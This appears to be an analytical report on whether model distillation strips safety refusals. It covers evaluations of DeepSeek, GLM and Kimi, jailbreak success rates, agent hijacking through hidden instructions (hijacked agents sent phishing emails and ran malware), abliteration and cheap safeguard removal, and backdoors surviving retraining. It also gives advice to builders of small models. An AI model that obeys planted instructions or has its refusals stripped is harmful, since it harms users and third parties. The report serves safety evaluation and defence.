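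The agencies connect DeepSeek's campaign to R1, but every Claude and Gemini model on SecureWorld's list for DeepSeek came out after the original R1. Those models can only have contributed to later versions, so they can't explain the weak refusals of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in early 2025. The advisory's tactics and remedies concern accounts, traffic and the theft of abilities, not how safely the resulting models behave.

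Some evidence of copying comes from sources other than the US government and the companies that accuse Chinese rivals. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

The chairmen of two House committees published their own report on 20 November, after collecting documents and briefings from three American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report warns that these models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. It also says that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu (also called Z.AI). This serious weakness comes from releasing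 the weights and would exist even if Zhipu had never distilled anything.

### Which safeguards a copy can lose

A commercial model has two kinds of safeguard, its trained tendency to refuse and the filters and classifiers that the company runs around it. A student trained on the model's answers can't acquire those filters and classifiers, however well it imitates the text, so Anthropic is right about this part of its safeguards. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters, whether or not its developer used distillation.

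The prompts Anthropic describes are also a reason to worry about trained refusals. Its sample prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and the campaigns focused on similarly useful skills, so the answers probably contained few refusals for a student to copy. As in the earlier experiments with harmless data, a student could then lose refusals it already had, or never learn any. Subliminal learning is unlikely to transfer Claude's refusals, because outsiders do not have Claude's starting parameters.

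If safeguards disappear this way, "strip" is a misleading word, because a developer could end up with a less safe model without trying to remove anything, just by asking the teacher only about code and mathematics. A developer can also compensate by adding its own refusals to the training data. The finished model's safety depends on all of its training, and Claude's answers may be a small part of that.

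Anthropic could test its claim more directly than anyone else, because it has both the distillers' prompts and Claude's answers. It could count the refusals in those answers, then train an open base model on a sample of the exchanges and a control student on a different model's answers to the same prompts. If both students refused equally rarely, the choice of prompts would be a more likely cause than anything specific to Claude. Adding refusals to the training data would then show how easily a developer could restore the missing behavior.

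### How much the copied text contributes

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubts that copying explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount compared with the roughly 20 billion in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning dataset.

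Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most about 4 billion tokens. Lambert expects that they had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model. He also argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own answers. He adds that training on a teacher's text sometimes makes a student worse.

A small effect on ability doesn't guarantee a small effect on safety. In earlier experiments, a few thousand examples changed how student models behaved. But those examples usually made up all or most of the students' fine-tuning data, whereas a large developer would mix copied text with a lot of other data.

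Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want the US government to sanction the companies involved, but they too accept that the amount of ability transferred is unclear and disputed. Part of their safety argument is that developers may see less reason to pay for safety work if competitors can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Developers may also release riskier models, reasoning that equally dangerous Chinese models are already available.

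In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected US officials' accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry says that the accusations lack evidence and that they apply a double standard because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also cites large multinationals that call distillation a widely used technique.

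The US agencies agree that distillation is common in legitimate work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, but object to the scale and methods of the alleged distillation. Whether copying is legitimate has little bearing on whether it is safe. A student model can lose its refusals even when the teacher's owner has permitted the distillation, as Budathoki and colleagues' student models did.

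Lambert's doubts matter for safety. If Claude's text contributed little to a Chinese model, the model's weak refusals result mainly from its own developer's training. Distillation might have caused some of the weakness if the text contributed a lot, but the developer could still have added refusals afterwards.

### Evaluations of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of the accused companies' models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

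CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. On average, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

DeepSeek's next generation did no better in another group's tests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the subject. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes. A weakness that persists from one DeepSeek model to the next could easily come from the company's own training.

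Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was considerably more robust, although the US agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation as well. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) were mixed:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 malicious cyber requests | Refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 exploit-development tasks for agents | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models but fewer than other Chinese models |
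| 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Automated search for new hijacking attacks | Resisted longer than other open-weight models but less long than closed American ones |

These results are hard to reconcile with the statement in the House China Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* that Chinese open-weight models "lack guardrails". GLM-5.2 had some effective safeguards and some serious gaps. For example, it refused a cyber request with a clearly malicious purpose, but it would build an exploit when the request gave no such purpose. We don't know how much text from GPT-5.5 or Claude went into GLM-5.2, but an accusation of distillation is evidently a poor predictor of a model's behavior.

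CAISI's safeguard tests don't isolate differences in trained refusals between GLM-5.2 and the American models. CAISI left the American companies' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.AI might add to its own service. This is a fair comparison of what the public can use, but the gap on biology questions may come partly from the American companies' classifiers.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. But it was less capable than the best American models, which the institutes tested with filters off. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the American models reached step 28.5.

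The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a dataset copied from Claude would contain few answers to such requests. In that case, the teacher's safeguards would have limited the student's abilities without teaching it to refuse. This is plausible but untested, and the limit may not last long. The House chairmen report that by September an American developer had found Zhipu's newest model able to build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release.

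Kimi has done well on standard refusal tests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found Kimi K2.6 effectively level with Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 across five safety tests, compared with 93.6 for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ubicloud warns buyers not to rely on headline benchmarks alone, but its results still fit poorly with a simple version of the claim that safeguards are lost in distillation. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot, Kimi's developer, collected more than 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet Kimi refused more reliably. This doesn't show that copying Claude improves safety either, because the comparison covers only two companies, which also differ in many other ways.

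The independent *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tried to compare Kimi K3 with and without its developer's filter. It tested Moonshot's hosted service with reasoning and the filter on, then a third party's copy of the weights with both off. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the reasoning instead of the filter.

None of these evaluations included a control student, so they can help someone choose a model or a teacher but can't isolate the effect of training on American models' outputs.

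### A second step into a small model

The accused companies' flagship models are too large for most people to run, so a developer who wants a small model may distil one of them again. DeepSeek did this with R1. Faults can then pass from the closed model to the large open one, and from there to the small one.

If the same transfer ratio applied at each step, inherited faults would fade quickly. Suppose the first teacher's fault adds 40 percentage points to its rate of unsafe answers, and each step passes on 30% of the increase. The large open model would inherit 12 points and the small one 3.6. Ordinary erosion of safety training, however, can happen again at each step. If training on harmless answers adds 10 points each time, the large model's developer might remove the first 10 with safety training, but training the small model would still add another 10.

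This is an extrapolation from single-step experiments, and some faults grow instead of fading. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, the student sometimes inserted planted advertisements more often than its teacher. Still, for a fault that fades this way, the builder of the small model has more to gain from controlling the last step than from tracing the source of the large model's data.

Many developers skip the second distillation and retrain the open model directly. Anysphere disclosed after releasing its coding model, Composer 2, that it had built the model on Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). A retrained model starts from the original's parameters, so it can keep backdoors and hidden abilities that a separately initialized student might not acquire. The House chairmen also point out that people can rename and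 redistribute such a model without mentioning its origin.

The origin of training text can be even harder to establish. Lawfare reports that some proxy services that resell access to Claude also sell Chinese model makers logs of their users' requests and Claude's responses. A builder who bought or downloaded text from such a source would have trouble checking which model wrote it. The logs could contain more refusals than text collected for coding practice, because ordinary users ask about a wider range of topics, but the builder would have to check that too.

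### Misuse and ordinary use

Someone who wants an open-weight model to help with a crime can fine-tune it on examples of compliance or use abliteration, which edits the parameters to remove the refusal direction, even if distillation has not weakened the model's refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. The House chairmen's estimate of a few thousand dollars was for a large model, and a small one should cost less to modify.

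If distillation has already removed the refusals, the attacker avoids this expense. That may matter to someone with little money or skill, but one capable person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with others. For deliberate misuse, the model's abilities matter much more than whether its refusals survived distillation. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, an attacker used a testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in the autumn of 2026. A student model that copied all of its teacher's refusals would still be dangerous when used by such an attacker if it had also copied enough skill.

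People who intend no harm, by contrast, use whatever model an app provides and have no reason to alter it. Suppose an app built on a small model handles a million conversations a month, and one in a thousand includes a request the model should decline. If distillation raises the model's compliance with those requests from 6% to 12%, the app gives 60 more harmful answers every month. Some might go to a teenager asking how to lose weight dangerously fast, or to someone in a crisis.

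Users can also be harmed by someone else's attack, such as when an assistant follows instructions hidden in an email. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest R1-distilled model followed planted instructions more often than its starting model did. An inherited habit of deleting files or accepting risks to other people can also cause harm that the user never asked for and might not notice until afterwards.

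The official reports concentrate on hostile states and criminals. When these groups use capable open weights, the loss of refusals adds fairly little to the danger. The loss puts ordinary users at greater risk, and the builder of a small model can do a lot to protect them.

### Checks for the builder of a small model

The first decision is which teacher to use. GLM-5.2's uneven results are a reason to test a possible teacher on the subjects and tasks the small model will handle, as well as on a general refusal benchmark. If the small model will use tools, the tests also need to include hidden instructions and ambiguous tasks that allow either a destructive or a reversible action. A finished model is probably a better teacher than an intermediate checkpoint, which may not have had its main safety training.

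The tests should use the same version of the teacher that will generate the training data, with the same settings. For example, CAISI tested a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2's weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users.

The builder should also test the student before training and keep a copy of it as a baseline.

Someone who downloads a teacher has no unmodified version of it from which to train a control student. One substitute is a second student that gets answers to the same prompts from a different teacher. Another is a student that trains on human-written answers. These controls are less precise, because the teachers or sources differ in many ways, but they can still guide the choice of remedy:

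| What the tests show | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The student and its controls all refuse less than before | Ordinary erosion | Add refusals to the training data |
| Only the chosen teacher's student becomes less safe | Something in that teacher's answers | Replace the teacher |
| The student refused little before training and still does | It never learned to refuse | Add refusals from a model that has them |
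| The student refuses harmful and harmless requests alike | Too few harmless examples that resemble harmful ones | Add such examples |

The controls can train on part of the data to save money, as long as the student they are compared with trains on the same amount. A small trial may miss traits that appear only after many examples, so finding no problem is less informative than finding one. Results can also vary greatly between training runs, as they did for Dang and colleagues' agents. A builder who can afford only a few runs should repeat the most important comparison instead of testing many teachers once each.

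The training data should include refusals from the start. If the student already refuses some requests, its own refusals are a good source, but a base model will need refusals from another model or from people. The data should also include harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as how to store a medicine safely alongside how to poison someone with it.

After training, the builder should repeat the original tests using the format and system prompts that users will have, and test again after compressing the model to run on a phone or laptop. Filtering the teacher's answers can't replace these tests, since an unsafe tendency can survive in data that looks harmless. A builder who hosts the model can also add a separate classifier for inputs and outputs.

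### Limits on closed teachers

Several of these steps are difficult or forbidden when the teacher is a closed model. Lambert notes in his Interconnects post that providers' terms have long prohibited customers from using outputs to build competing models, and that no provider has acted against a smaller model builder for this. The prohibition still applies, and a company that plans to sell its model has more to lose than a hobbyist.

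The terms permit some distillation. Wildeford and Bearman point out that OpenAI and Google Cloud offer official distillation services to their customers. These services may suit a company that wants a small model for a narrow internal task, but they would not necessarily allow it to release a general assistant that competes with the teacher model.

For a competing model, the prohibition covers some of the safety measures as well as the main training data. The builder can't train a control student on a second closed model's answers or use a closed model's refusals as training examples. Using a closed model to grade answers during training is probably off limits too, since Anthropic counted grading requests as part of DeepSeek's distillation campaign. Grading a finished student is different because the grades aren't used to train it, but the builder should still check the provider's terms.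 Builders can always run tests that involve only their own student.

Builders also face technical obstacles. They can't use logit distillation, and without the frontier model's parameters they can't examine its refusal direction or check its internals for signs of a backdoor.

A provider may also change its model's answers without warning. The three US agencies recommend doing this to suspected distillers, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning or varying the style. They want providers to tell safety researchers about the changes, but as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, a provider could mistake an ordinary customer for a distiller. A builder who tests a closed teacher with a few hundred prompts and then requests 100,000 answers could therefore train on text from what is effectively a different teacher. The safety tests would need to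 include a sample of the collected answers.

An open-weight teacher avoids this problem because the builder can keep the exact file they tested. Its licence may still impose conditions. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so a builder should read the licence before generating any training data.
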